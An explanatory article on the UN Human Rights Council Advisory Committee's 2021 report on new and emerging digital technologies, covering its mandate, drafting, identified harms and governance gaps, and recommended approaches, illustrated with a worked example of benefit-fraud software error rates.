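# The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's 2021 report on new and emerging digital technologies (A/HRC/47/52)

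## Who asked for the report, who wrote it, and what authority does it have?

The Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Possible impacts, opportunities and challenges of new and emerging digital technologies* is a 19-page United Nations report, dated 19 May 2021, on how digital technologies affect human rights. It covers technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), the Internet of things, blockchain and cloud computing. Its symbol, A/HRC/47/52, marks it as document 52 of the Human Rights Council's forty-seventh session. The Council, a body of 47 member states that meets in Geneva, had ordered the study two years earlier. Its Advisory Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, wrote the report.

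How much weight a government or company should give such a report depends on where the body that wrote it sits in the UN's human rights system. Several UN human rights bodies have similar names but quite different powers.

### The UN bodies involved

The Human Rights Council consists of governments, whose diplomats debate human rights and adopt resolutions on them. The Council also runs the Universal Periodic Review, in which other states review each UN member's human rights record every four and a half years, as UN Indonesia's *United Nations Human Rights Council* explains. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) is the UN's human rights secretariat. Its staff organise meetings, support the experts and write their own reports.

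The Council appoints the special procedures, independent experts who each report on one theme or one country. They are not UN staff and receive no salary. UN Geneva (2026) counted 46 thematic and 13 country mandates as of November 2025. Some of these experts had addressed new digital technologies before the Advisory Committee did. In 2018, the special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression gave the General Assembly a report on AI and the information environment, according to the Geneva Internet Platform. The treaty bodies are a separate group of expert committees that monitor whether states keep the human rights treaties they have joined.

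The Advisory Committee has limited power, as some governments wanted. When states debated the design of a new expert body in 2006, most agreed that it needed a clear and broad mandate, but they disagreed over how close it should come to actual violations. Some delegations wanted its advice to focus on the protection and promotion of rights, while others wanted to keep it out of protection issues, UN Geneva (2006) reported. The Council settled the matter in 2007 with resolution 5/1, its institution-building text. The resulting Committee serves as a think tank that provides studies and research-based advice when the Council requests them, according to the UN Geneva press release *Human Rights Council Advisory Committee concludes its twenty-first session* (2018). UN News' *UN rights body’s ‘think tank’ kicks off inaugural session* reports that the Committee can make suggestions to the Council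 but cannot adopt resolutions or decisions of the kind that states adopt.

Governments also choose the members. States nominate candidates after consulting national human rights institutions and civil society, and the Council elects them by secret ballot, under the procedure in the UN Human Rights Council's *Election of members of the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2017). Africa and Asia have five seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean three, Western European and other states three, and Eastern Europe two. Members serve in a personal capacity and are not bound by instructions from their governments. They serve three-year terms and can be re-elected once. The study later lost its lead author because of this limit.

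### Treaties, resolutions and expert studies

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. For example, states that have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must protect privacy, whether their officials are opening letters or scanning faces with software.

A Council resolution is soft law, meaning that it guides states' conduct without legally binding them. Inside the UN, though, a resolution has practical force, because the Council can use it to assign work to OHCHR or to its own experts. The Council used a resolution to request this report from its Advisory Committee.

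An expert study ranks lower still, since no state has agreed to its contents. Any treaty obligation it restates is binding because of the treaty, and anything new it proposes has only its reasoning behind it until a government, a legislature or the Council takes it up. Existing obligations and new proposals are easy to confuse in this field. *Digital Technologies and Human Rights* (2022), by the International Commission of Jurists, observed that the law that already applies to digital technology usually gets less attention than policy frameworks that do not start from rights.

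Companies raise a further difficulty. They build and run most of the technology in question, but they cannot join human rights treaties. The UN's main answer is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in resolution 17/4 on 16 June 2011. They have three parts:

- States have a duty to protect people from human rights abuses, including abuses by companies, through laws, policies and enforcement.
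- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate. In practice they should carry out human rights due diligence, which means continuing work to find, prevent and account for the harm they cause or contribute to.
- Victims should have access to remedy, through courts or through other complaint procedures that states and companies provide.

The Guiding Principles are also soft law. If an automated system wrongly refuses someone a loan, she cannot sue under the Principles alone. She needs a national law that gives her a claim, and the part of the Principles on the state's duty is meant to push governments to pass such laws.

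### What the Council asked for

The UN Human Rights Council requested the report in resolution 41/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2019), which it adopted without a vote on 11 July 2019. A "core group" of Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, the Republic of Korea and Singapore has led the Council's work under this title. The Korean ambassador named the six countries in a later statement, Lee (2021), in *HRC48*.

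In 2018 alone, the Council had adopted resolutions on privacy in the digital age and on human rights on the Internet, each covering one right or one medium. In 2019 states wanted somebody to look at the whole field because the possible effects of rapid technological change, they wrote, "are not fully understood". In the preamble, they also recognized that digital technologies have the potential to support the rights of people with disabilities, gender equality and development, and that rapid change affects states differently according to their capacities and level of development.

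The UN Human Rights Council gave the Committee a task in three parts:

- to report on the possible impacts, opportunities and challenges of new and emerging digital technologies for human rights;
- to map the relevant initiatives that the UN already had under way;
- to recommend how the Council, its special procedures and its subsidiary bodies could address the opportunities, challenges and gaps.

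In the last item, States asked only what the Council and its own experts could do. They did not ask for a draft treaty, a model law or a code for technology companies, so any advice the Committee offered to legislators or firms would go beyond the literal request.

The Council also required the Committee to seek input from governments, regional organisations, national human rights institutions, companies, engineers, universities and civil society. Within the UN, it had to consult OHCHR, the special procedures, the treaty bodies, other agencies and the Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation. The Committee had to do this "from within existing resources", which in UN budget language means with no new money. The report was due at the Council's forty-seventh session, in mid-2021, with an oral progress report at a panel discussion a year earlier.

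A small group of experts had about two years and no extra funds to survey most of modern computing and nearly all of human rights law. Those terms favoured a study based on written submissions and existing literature over one with its own fieldwork or technical tests.

Adoption without a vote is weak evidence of agreement. It means that no state objected strongly enough to force a vote on a request for a study. Governments that disagree about surveillance, encryption or online speech can all accept a study of them.

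### From questionnaire to final text

At its twenty-third session, the first after the resolution, the Committee set up a drafting group. Changrok Soh, a member from the Republic of Korea, led the drafting. The Committee then invited states and others to submit evidence. The deadline was 15 October 2019, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Call for input*.

A questionnaire accompanied the invitation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Questionnaire on new and emerging digital technologies and human rights* reproduces its core questions. The Committee first asked how the technologies help human rights and what the main risks are. It also asked whether the challenges are unprecedented or whether earlier cases help people understand them, and whether the existing international human rights framework is "adequate to safeguard human rights in an era of rapid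 technological innovation". If not, it asked what reforms the framework needs.

If existing law is adequate, courts, regulators and treaty bodies only have to interpret it, apply it to new facts and enforce it. If it is not, states have to negotiate new rules, which takes years, and some may use the negotiations to weaken protections already in force. The rights could also be sufficient but the duties they create for companies and states too vague to enforce.

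Submissions also came from outside the usual human rights circles. The digital law group at Herbert Smith Freehills, a commercial law firm, sent one in October 2019 and later presented its view in *Our take on the human rights challenges facing businesses deploying new tech*. UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission*, written by academics at an Australian university, comments on terminology and scope. It also raises concerns about mass surveillance, digital censorship and the power of private companies over expression, and gives technology that helps migrant workers as an example of a benefit.

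The pandemic then forced the Committee to postpone its twenty-fifth session from 17–21 August 2020 to 15–19 February 2021, when members met partly in Geneva and partly by video link. Soh's term ended on 30 September 2020, so he could no longer present the draft as a member. The Committee invited him back as a panellist, and he presented it on 17 February 2021 as its former rapporteur (the member responsible for drafting a text).

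The Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its twenty-fifth session* (2021) contains a list of those who spoke on the draft:

| Speakers | Names |
|---|---|
| Committee members | Nadia Amal Bernoussi, Lazhari Bouzid, José Augusto Lindgren Alves, Xinsheng Liu, Javier Palummo, Dheerujlall Seetulsingh, Catherine Van de Heyning |
| States | Cameroon (for the African Group), Republic of Korea (for the core group), India, Panama, Russian Federation, China; Tunisia two days later |
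| Intergovernmental organisation | European Union |
| Non-governmental organisations | New Humanity, Institute for NGO Research, La Manif pour tous |

The list includes no technology company or technical body, although the Council had named both among the parties to consult. They had been free to answer the questionnaire, but only observer states, the European Union and non-governmental organisations joined the members at the session. The three non-governmental organisations were not a cross-section of digital rights groups. One of them, La Manif pour tous, is a French movement that grew out of opposition to same-sex marriage. It also sent the session's only written statement from a non-governmental organisation. Civil society groups with more of a stake in technology policy followed the draft from outside. One of them, ECNL, complained of too little attention to dialogue and participation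 in its *Briefer on the UN Study “New and emerging digital technologies”* (2021).

The Committee's own decisions partly support that complaint. For a parallel study on women's representation in UN human rights bodies, members recorded a questionnaire and four regional consultations. Their decision on the digital study mentions meetings and "the different views expressed" there, but no regional consultations. Governments seem to have had good access, since Lee later thanked the Committee, on behalf of the six sponsors, for drafting "in close consultation with the Member States, including the core group".

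Some of the independent experts who worked on the study came from states that had sponsored the request for it. The Republic of Korea belonged to the core group of sponsors and spoke for it in February 2021. Soh is Korean, as is Buhm-Suk Baek, whom the Committee appointed to replace him as rapporteur on 19 February. The drafting group of 11 also included a member from Brazil, another sponsor. None of this shows that any government steered the text. Members serve in a personal capacity, and Elizabeth Salmón of Peru chaired the group, which also had members from China, India, the Russian Federation, Egypt and Belgium, whose governments are unlikely to share one view of the Internet.

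In February, instead of adopting the draft, the Committee told the drafting group to revise it in the light of the discussion, circulate it electronically to all 18 members for approval, and submit it in time for the Council's forty-seventh session. The last changes therefore came by correspondence, without another public meeting on the text. The final report is dated exactly three months after that decision and reached the Council on time. At the same session, the Committee adopted its study on women's representation, leaving only the finishing work to that study's rapporteur. The Committee was working on four studies that week, including one on terrorism that had already missed several deadlines and needed another extension.

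### What the report can and cannot do

The report is not legally binding. A state breaks no law by ignoring its recommendations, a company faces no penalty for ignoring them, and a person who has suffered harm cannot bring a case under the report. The Committee has no power to demand information from governments or companies, or to check what they did with its advice. Judges and legislators may cite the report as a considered reading of existing law, but they don't have to accept that reading.

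It has more direct influence through the Council, which can turn a suggestion into an instruction. In July 2021 the UN Human Rights Council (2021) welcomed the Committee's work and took note of the report in resolution 47/23. In UN usage, "taking note" signals neither approval nor disapproval. But the resolution also gave OHCHR new assignments, and Global Partners Digital's *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023) traces one of them to the Committee. The Committee had called for a systematic review of human rights and new technologies across the UN. States included the request in the resolution, and OHCHR later produced a report on technical standards.

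## What harms and governance gaps does the report identify?

The Committee defined new and emerging digital technologies very broadly. Paragraph 3 of its report begins by applying the term to "technological innovations that transform the boundaries between virtual, physical and biological spaces" (quoted in McGregor, *Researching the Human Rights Impact of New and Emerging Digital Technologies*). The Committee also included techniques for datafication (turning people, objects and practices into digital data), distributing data and automating decisions. It gave AI, the Internet of things, blockchain and cloud computing as examples and left the list open.

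Park (2021), of the digital rights group Open Net Korea, summarised the report with paragraph numbers in *New Technologies and the UN*, a talk given eight days after the report's date. He gave the definition in the same words that McGregor quotes from the final text. But the February draft may have had the same definition, so Park may have used the draft, and his summary could differ from the final text in places.

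### What the definition covers

The definition depends on what a system does with data, and hardly at all on how engineers built it. An automated benefits system can fall under it whether it uses hand-written rules or a neural network. The definition also covers products the Committee did not have to predict, such as chatbots built on large language models, which came into mass use after 2021.

However, this definition would be of little use to a legislator. A law must make clear which companies it applies to, and nearly every organisation with a computer distributes data. The Committee's four examples also raise different problems. Records on a blockchain are hard to delete, which matters to people with a legal right to have their data erased. With cloud computing, lawyers have to work out which countries' courts and police can reach data that a company stores abroad. The report covers all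 of this in 19 pages, so it has little room for any one technology.

In its evidence to the Committee, UNSW Allens Hub warned against concentrating on newness. It pointed out that people often use "artificial intelligence" as a new name for software or algorithms, and that many of the government systems that harm people are technically simple. One example was Australia's automated debt collection system, known as Robodebt, which spread a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would divide her annual income of 26,000 dollars by 26 and treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported no income. The government would then demand back benefits that she was entitled to.

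It is unclear whether the Committee's definition covers this case. The system made decisions automatically, so it fits the second part of the definition. But simple division hardly transforms the boundary between virtual and physical space, and nothing about it was new. The academics had recommended studying a broad range of practices that affect rights, including new uses of old techniques, and had advised against tying any new right or principle to a particular technology. The Committee still emphasized novelty, as the Council's title for the study more or less required.

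### Benefits and harms

In paragraph 6 the Committee described a "physical-digital-physical loop", in which data flow from the real world to the Internet and back. For example, a wrist-worn heart monitor sends readings to a server, software detects an irregular rhythm, and the wearer gets a message advising them to see a doctor. A police camera is part of the same kind of loop when software matches a face and an officer stops the person.

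In paragraph 10, the Committee saw two main benefits. People can communicate and share ideas around the world far more easily, which helps them exercise their rights. The technologies can also directly extend what people can do in the physical world, such as when a phone reads a street sign aloud to a blind person. The UNSW academics were more guarded, noting that the platforms that help migrant workers access justice can also expose them to privacy and security risks and defamation claims.

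The Committee grouped the harms under seven headings, shown here in its order. The examples and rights beside the headings are illustrations, not the Committee's wording.

| Harm | How technology can cause it | Rights affected |
|---|---|---|
| Datafication and loss of privacy | Apps and sensors record daily life, and companies combine the records to infer things a person never disclosed, such as a pregnancy | Privacy |
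| Cybersecurity and integrity | An attacker breaks into a hospital's database and steals or alters patient records | Privacy, health |
| Quality and authenticity of information | Recommendation software spreads false stories because they attract clicks | Access to information, political participation |
| Radicalization, segregation and discrimination | A hiring model learns from past decisions and repeats their bias | Equality and non-discrimination |
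| Disempowerment and inequality | A government moves benefit claims online, and people without a connection lose access | Social security |
| Mass surveillance and overreaching Internet regulation | Cameras with face recognition identify everyone at a protest, or a vague law leads platforms to delete lawful posts | Privacy, assembly, expression |
| Cyberviolence | Someone posts intimate images of a former partner without her consent | Privacy, security of person |

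Governments cannot always reduce one of these harms without adding to another. They usually respond to disinformation, radicalization and cyberviolence by regulating the Internet more heavily, but the Committee also counted excessive regulation as a harm. For example, a law against false news can protect voters or be used by a minister to silence a newspaper. The UNSW academics added that censorship and surveillance do the most harm to already marginalised groups, including LGBTI people.

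The Committee treated AI as one of several technologies that can cause these harms, and did not name it in any of the seven headings. It discussed AI more directly when addressing business and military interests.

### Unclear rules and uneven attention

A governance gap can exist because no rule covers a harm, the rule is unclear, or a clear rule isn't effectively enforced. The Committee instead divided gaps into conceptual and operational ones. Roughly, conceptual gaps lie in how lawyers, researchers and officials understand the technologies, and operational gaps lie in the institutions that have to act.

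In paragraph 49, the Committee argued that new technologies are creating a fundamentally different world that does not fit traditional ways of thinking. It therefore wanted people to consider how to adapt human rights treaties, and related documents and practices, to digital conditions. Park's summary of this paragraph gives no specific case, but discrimination law offers one. Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, religion, property "or other status". A lender's software may sort applicants by the phone they use or the time they fill in the form. If the type of phone acts as a proxy for ethnic origin, a court can treat the practice as indirect discrimination. If the group matches no recognised ground, its members may all be disadvantaged without knowing they belong to a group, and a court has to decide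 whether "other status" covers them.

Robodebt does not fit the Committee's claim well, because existing legal concepts were enough to show that the state was demanding money people did not owe. The phrase "fundamentally different" suits only some digital harms, and the definition is so broad that it is hard to tell which ones the Committee had in mind.

According to paragraph 51, the other conceptual gap is that researchers and policymakers give too much priority to some types of system, or to the harms that these systems cause. The European Union had made this point to the Committee, arguing that freedom of expression, hate speech, disinformation and privacy were well covered, while disempowerment and inequality remained under-researched.

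The Committee's own headings also lean towards the familiar subjects. Privacy, information and surveillance each have one, and only "disempowerment and inequality" deals mainly with economic and social life. This kind of imbalance can easily carry over into work that relies on UN reports. The International Commission of Jurists drew mostly on reports from the UN human rights system when it outlined the main rights issues in 2022, so it likely missed whatever the UN had overlooked. Still, the UN had not entirely neglected the less familiar subjects, as its special rapporteurs had already reported on digital welfare systems and on racial discrimination in emerging technologies by 2021.

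### Weak enforcement

In paragraph 53, the Committee saw a growing mismatch between the complexity of the issues and the resources of the UN's human rights mechanisms, which have to do more with less. Human rights defenders also have to keep up with technical change. The Committee faced the resource problem itself, since the Council had ordered this study without providing money for it.

Money matters here because discovering a digital violation often takes expert work, such as testing the system or obtaining its records. Unlike a prisoner beaten by guards, who knows what happened, a job applicant may not know that software rejected her before any person read her application. If she does not know, she files no complaint, and no court or treaty body hears the case.

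More money would not solve every problem. The UNSW academics cited the response to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the United States and its allies. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on privacy in the digital age that December, and courts developed privacy law, but few concrete protections were in place six years later. They attributed the difficulty of curbing surveillance to the complexity of the digital environment and the UN's institutional limits.

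The Committee also argued, in paragraph 57, that because new technologies are economically and strategically necessary, attempts to build human rights into them may meet resistance when security or profit is at stake. Its example was AI, which has clear military potential in recognising patterns and targeting weapons, and which security bodies were already using. A government that buys such software is both its regulator and a customer, and extra staff for the treaty bodies would not remove that conflict of interest.

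The Committee cited private-sector estimates that AI could generate between $77 billion and $3.9 trillion in revenue by 2023. The upper figure is about fifty times the lower one, probably because the two measure different things, such as spending on AI products and the total value that businesses gain from using them. The range is useless as a forecast, but the Committee's argument depends only on a lot of money being at stake.

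### Limited reach over companies

In paragraph 56, the Committee identified the private sector's growing prominence and its role in protecting human rights as another gap. It wrote that technologies such as AI, virtual reality and blockchain do not affect people in isolation, because they are integral to business models.

A video app might be free to use because advertisers pay for viewers' attention. An auditor could test its recommendation software for racial bias, find none and approve it. The audit would miss that the software keeps a 14-year-old watching past midnight because the company earns more when she does. To remove that harm, the company would have to change how it makes money. The Committee recognised in paragraph 57 that competition can discourage companies from examining their business models. A company that gives up a profitable practice on its own may lose business to a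 rival that keeps it.

The Guiding Principles do not legally bind companies. The UNSW submission cites work by Monika Zalnieriute, one of the Hub's researchers. She considers the existing framework inadequate because it binds only states, and she argues for binding obligations on companies as well.

The submission also mentions consumer law, which already binds companies. Legislators could revise it to deal with connected devices, so that the buyer of an insecure baby monitor could sue over a faulty product without proving a human rights violation. So a willing government can close much of this gap at home, but that is harder when the company operates from another country or when the government wants the data the company collects.

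### Scattered work at the UN

The Council had asked the Committee to map the UN's existing initiatives. Park describes the Committee's remedy as a "holistic approach", which makes sense only if that existing work is too scattered, though he doesn't list fragmentation as a separate gap.

Yilma (2023), in *Emerging Technologies and Human Rights at the United Nations*, found two kinds of fragmentation in the Council's work. Its resolutions on new and emerging technologies increasingly merge into older series of resolutions on other subjects. The Council has also begun to adopt separate resolutions on particular technologies, such as neurotechnology, and each starts its own smaller debate. Yilma saw this as a problem especially for the Global South, where few countries have their own rules on these technologies. A coherent UN process could eventually produce a model law for them, with more universal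 backing than rules written in Europe or North America.

The Committee's broad definition covers the whole field with a single term, which gives UN bodies a reason to read each other's work, even if no legislator could copy the definition into a statute. OHCHR later listed the gaps it found in a 2024 mapping report, and WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 HRC Study Guide* (2025) reproduces that list for students at a model UN conference.

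### New rights or existing law?

Specialists disagree about whether the problem in paragraph 49 requires new rights or better use of existing ones. A meeting at Wilton Park, a British conference centre for diplomats and policy experts, took the second view in late 2023. According to Wilton Park's *Strengthen implementation of existing human rights, rather than redefine the frameworks*, effective protection does not require new human rights, because lawyers can interpret existing law to account for technological change. Renegotiating texts that states have already agreed on also risks weakening them. For example, a government that dislikes limits on surveillance could use the negotiations to demand a wider exception for national security.

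This side has some historical support. The Covenant's article on privacy dates from 1966 and does not mention computers. In 1988 the Human Rights Committee, the Covenant's treaty body, nevertheless interpreted the article, without any amendment to its text, as requiring laws on how public authorities and private bodies collect and store personal information on computers.

Yuval Shany, an international lawyer and former member of that treaty body, accepted much of this in a white paper on AI and human rights. He wrote that existing law already supplies many standards for AI, including the rights to equality and privacy, and that many institutions can adapt them by interpretation. But he also proposed seven principles that a future international AI bill of human rights should arguably contain, and recommended developing them through soft law for now.

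Neither side was asking for immediate treaty negotiations, but they differ over whether a separate list of rights covering AI would add anything. Such a list could make implied protections explicit. For example, no universal human rights treaty expressly gives people the right to have a person review an automated decision, although a court might derive one from the right to an effective remedy. The UNSW academics' warning about tying rights to a technology counts against a separate list. If a bill of rights covered only AI, a government could defend a system like Robodebt by arguing that it only does division and so isn't AI.

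Inequality is harder to address by interpreting existing rights. In 2011 Frank La Rue, then the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, proposed considering Internet access in human rights terms. The UNSW submission raises the question of whether freedom of expression could extend to unequal access to communications. Courts have long experience of stopping governments from censoring speakers, but judges are usually more reluctant to order public spending, which a duty to connect a village to the Internet would require.

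The Committee's view was closer to the Wilton Park position. It wrote of adapting treaties, documents and practices, which could mean anything from a new interpretation to a formal amendment, and paragraph 49, as Park summarises it, does not call for a new right. Even if states agreed on a new right, several of the other gaps would remain, since it would not fund investigators or make targeting software less attractive to an army.

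The UN has since done more to explain existing law. The High Commissioner for Human Rights published a report on 18 June 2026 clarifying states' obligations throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

### The causes behind the harms

McGregor argues that research on technology and human rights as a whole describes effects on rights better than the power structures and opacity behind them. Opacity can have several layers, since a company may keep its software secret, its engineers may be unable to explain a particular result, and the people affected may not know that the system exists. In a submission on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, A. Lee similarly found that existing studies concentrate on the impact and overlook the origin and process that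 cause it.

The criticism applies more to the Committee's list of harms than to its analysis of gaps. Headings such as "discrimination" and "cyberviolence" describe what happens to people but leave out who profits from it or who could stop it. But in paragraphs 56 and 57 the Committee looked at power, in the form of business models, competition and military demand. It was less able to deal with opacity, because it had no power to demand information and depended on what others had already uncovered.

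## What regulation does the report recommend, and would it work?

To close these gaps, the Committee proposed a "holistic" approach with three parts, which deal in turn with how people understand technology, how they apply human rights to it and how they govern it. Its president, Ajai Malhotra, presented the three parts to the Council on 30 September 2021, according to the Geneva Centre's *Interactive dialogue with the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2021).

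The word "holistic" comes from the Council's resolution 41/11, in which states asked how the Council and its experts could address the gaps "in a holistic, inclusive and pragmatic manner". The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee (2021) repeated the phrase in its February decision on the draft. Hardly anyone would argue against a holistic approach, so the word alone gives a government little to act on.

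Given the gaps the Committee found, a holistic understanding of technology should mean examining a system together with its data, its business model and the people who act on its results. An accuracy test on face recognition software, for example, would not show that police had filled the watchlist with people from one protest. Design matters too. The International Commission of Jurists noted that face recognition built with racially biased data will produce results with the same bias.

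A holistic approach to human rights would consider every right that a technology affects, including the economic and social rights that the European Union had called under-researched. Global Challenges' *Governance of Digital Technologies and Human Rights* (2022) similarly argues that governance has to go beyond data protection. Internet shutdowns, for example, cut people off from emergency services, health information, mobile banking and educational materials, according to the International Commission of Jurists. Officials who treat a shutdown only as a matter of free speech will miss these effects.

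Holistic governance is about who acts. When an employer uses hiring software, a data protection authority can check how it collected applicants' data, and an equality body can check for discrimination. If each body assumes the other has examined the software, applicants gain little protection.

All this takes money and staff, and the Committee had found that the UN's human rights mechanisms were already short of resources. A regulator with the same problem could not examine every right and every system at once, and the three parts, as Malhotra presented them, include no way to decide what to examine first.

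### What the Committee asked of the UN, states and companies

The Committee responded to the scattered work of UN bodies by calling for a systematic review across the UN, which meant more study rather than law. A review can show that two bodies are doing the same job, but it cannot make either of them stop. In 2023, after the Council had given OHCHR further tasks, Global Partners Digital still warned of duplicated effort in "an already overcrowded field".

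The Committee also suggested further research it could do itself, including a study of new technologies in the military field. Egypt objected to that study and wanted the work limited to civilian uses, even though the Committee had warned that military interests could obstruct human rights protection. Panama expressed interest. Malhotra replied that the Committee was ready to carry out whatever the Council requested.

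According to Global Partners Digital, the Committee outlined best practices for states at the national and regional levels. These can give a legislature facing unclear rules a starting point that another country has tried. But they are only guidance, and they may depend on institutions that other countries lack. For example, requiring companies to file impact assessments achieves little if the data protection authority has four employees and no engineer to review them.

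The Geneva Centre's record of Malhotra's speech includes no separate recommendation for companies. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should already carry out human rights due diligence, which addresses the gap in the UN's reach over business, but this too is only guidance. The Committee's point about competition is a strong argument for legislation, which can make all the rivals in a market give up a harmful practice at the same time.

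### Rights, ethics and risk

Human-rights-based regulation starts from the rights people already have. Legislators identify whose rights a system affects, which company or public body owes those people a duty, and where they can complain if it breaches that duty.

Voluntary ethics principles start from values such as fairness, which a company selects, interprets and can later abandon. Google pledged in its 2018 AI principles not to build AI for weapons, then removed the pledge in February 2025. Nobody outside the company had a legal right to stop it. A company can adopt ethics principles quickly and apply them to harms that no law covers. But they are a poor safeguard against the pressures that worried the Committee, because a company is most likely to drop a principle when keeping it becomes expensive.

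Under risk-based regulation, lawmakers sort systems by how much harm they could do and set stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. The European Commission proposed an AI law of this kind in April 2021, a month before the date of the Committee's report. It wanted to ban a few practices, require testing, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, and leave most other systems with few new duties. The high-risk group included software that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits.

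Risk categories help companies by letting them look up what they have to do. The Commission's proposal did less for the people affected, who got no right to complain to a regulator. Categories can also mislead, because a simple program that wrongly cuts off one family's benefits violates their rights even if a regulator has classed it as low-risk.

In practice the two approaches overlap. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe. The *Guidance on Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2023), which the UN drafted for its own agencies, also supports setting priorities by risk. But a rights-based system only allows a less severe harm to be dealt with later, because the person still has the right and somebody still has to deal with the violation.

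Human rights law also gives a reason to ban a system that nobody could use lawfully, but governments have been reluctant to do so. When states renegotiated the Council's resolution on new technologies in 2023, Global Partners Digital and the free-expression group Article 19 wanted it to recommend halting or banning AI applications that are incompatible with human rights law. States wrote that certain applications "present an unacceptable risk to human rights", but left out the recommendation to halt or ban them.

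The rights-based approach is least helpful to an engineer who has to choose a number, such as how many mistakes a system may make. Specialists have kept working on such practical problems. Sonnenberg, Moosa and Limon contributed to an annual series of papers that began with a framework in 2022 and turned to technology startups in 2023. The title of the 2024 set included the words "From Concept to Implementation", so implementation evidently still needed work three years after the Committee's report.

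### When a state may restrict a right

A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions. Most of the rights at stake in digital technology do, including privacy, expression and peaceful assembly. A government that wants to restrict one of them has to pass four tests:

- Legality: a public law allows the restriction and is precise enough for people to know when officials may use it.
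- Legitimate aim: the government is pursuing a purpose that human rights law accepts, such as public safety or the rights of others.
- Necessity: the measure helps to achieve that aim, and no less intrusive measure would do the job.
- Proportionality: the benefit is large enough to justify the harm to people's rights.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists the permitted aims for restricting expression, while its article on privacy prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference. Human rights bodies interpret that phrase as requiring much the same tests. The government has to justify the restriction, so a protester does not have to prove that the police could have managed without face recognition.

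Governments rarely have trouble naming a legitimate aim. The International Commission of Jurists found that they usually cite public security and safety, and that laws criminalizing the use of digital tools often refer to terrorism, cybercrime or false news. It also found that states seldom considered human rights standards when they designed surveillance and contact-tracing measures during the pandemic, although protecting public health is a legitimate aim. Whether a measure is permissible therefore usually depends on the other three tests. An Internet shutdown during a riot may be meant to protect public safety, but it is disproportionate if it also stops a whole city from calling ambulances.

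Courts can apply these tests to complicated software. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to combine data from different agencies and flag people at risk of committing benefit or tax fraud. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, largely because the system was not transparent enough for anyone to check it.

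### An invented example: software that flags benefit fraud

Suppose a welfare agency buys software to flag fraud among 10,000 claimants, 200 of whom are committing it. The software catches 90% of the fraudsters, or 180 people, and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest claimants, or 490 people. About 73% of the 670 people it flags are therefore innocent.

The vendor could truthfully advertise this product as 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 people correctly. But a program that never flagged anyone would be right 98% of the time. Most of the flags are wrong because there are 49 honest claimants for every fraudster, so even a small error rate among honest people produces many false flags. The software still helps the agency decide where to look. If investigators picked 670 files at random, they could expect to find about 13 cases of fraud, compared with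 180 among the 670 files the software flags.

The table applies the restriction tests and the Guiding Principles to this case. It also draws on resolution 47/23, in which the UN Human Rights Council stressed human oversight, impact assessment and the participation of those with a stake in the technology. The steps are illustrative and are not the Committee's wording.

| Stage | Welfare agency | Vendor |
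|---|---|---|
| Before use | Confirms that a law allows it to combine the data, assesses the effects on rights, consults claimants, and tests the software on its own past cases | Looks for likely harms, and discloses the error rates, the source of the training data and the known limits |
| During use | Has an official investigate every flag before stopping a payment, tells claimants why the software flagged them, and counts mistakes by group | Corrects faults, reports every change to the software, and gives independent testers access |
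| After a mistake or the end of the contract | Repays lost benefits, hears appeals, publishes the results, and abandons the software if it fails | Helps find everyone a fault affected, contributes to compensation, and deletes claimants' data |

These duties begin before the agency starts using the software. The United Nations guidance covers design, acquisition, use and disposal, and the purchase is a particularly good time to act. An agency that leaves audit rights out of the contract may later be unable to explain its own decisions because the vendor treats the software as a trade secret.

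The agency has a legitimate aim, but it could fail the necessity test. Suppose it could instead compare claimants' declared incomes with tax records, and that this simple check caught 170 of the 200 fraudsters and wrongly flagged only 60 honest people. The agency would then struggle to justify collecting far more personal data to catch another ten.

Proportionality depends heavily on what the agency does after the system flags someone. If 490 innocent people receive a letter asking for a payslip, the harm is small, but if the agency freezes their payments for six weeks, some of them will miss their rent. The International Commission of Jurists warned about automated decisions to recover debts that do not exist, and about programs that wrongly deny benefits because their designers used biased data.

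Average figures can hide that bias. Suppose 2,000 of the honest claimants are immigrants and the software wrongly flags 200 of them, or 10%. It also wrongly flags 290 of the other 7,800 honest claimants, or just under 4%. The overall rate is still 5%, but an honest immigrant is more than two and a half times as likely to face an investigation as any other honest claimant. A 2020 United Nations report on racial discrimination explained that machine-learning systems can reproduce human bias from their data even without an explicit rule that stereotypes people. Another United Nations report from the same year found that the people most affected by the risks of new technologies are likely to be at the margins of society. Many people who depend on benefits are in that position.

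Human rights law forbids discrimination, but it does not specify which error rates must be equal. Suppose the agency adjusts the software so that it catches 90% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of honest people in every group. In a group of 10,000 with 100 fraudsters, it would flag 90 fraudsters and 495 honest people, so about 85% of those flagged would be innocent, compared with 73% in the original population. When fraud rates differ between groups, imperfect software cannot equalize both kinds of error and also make a flag equally reliable in every group, so someone has to make a partly political choice about which to equalize.

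The same is true of the overall error rate. The agency could set a stricter threshold, so that the software caught only 140 fraudsters but wrongly flagged just 98 honest people. The share of innocent people among those flagged would fall from 73% to 41%, but another 40 fraudsters would escape. Neither the Guiding Principles nor the four tests provide a figure for deciding whether this is better. Under them, though, the agency must give reasons for its choice, which a court or parliament can then examine.

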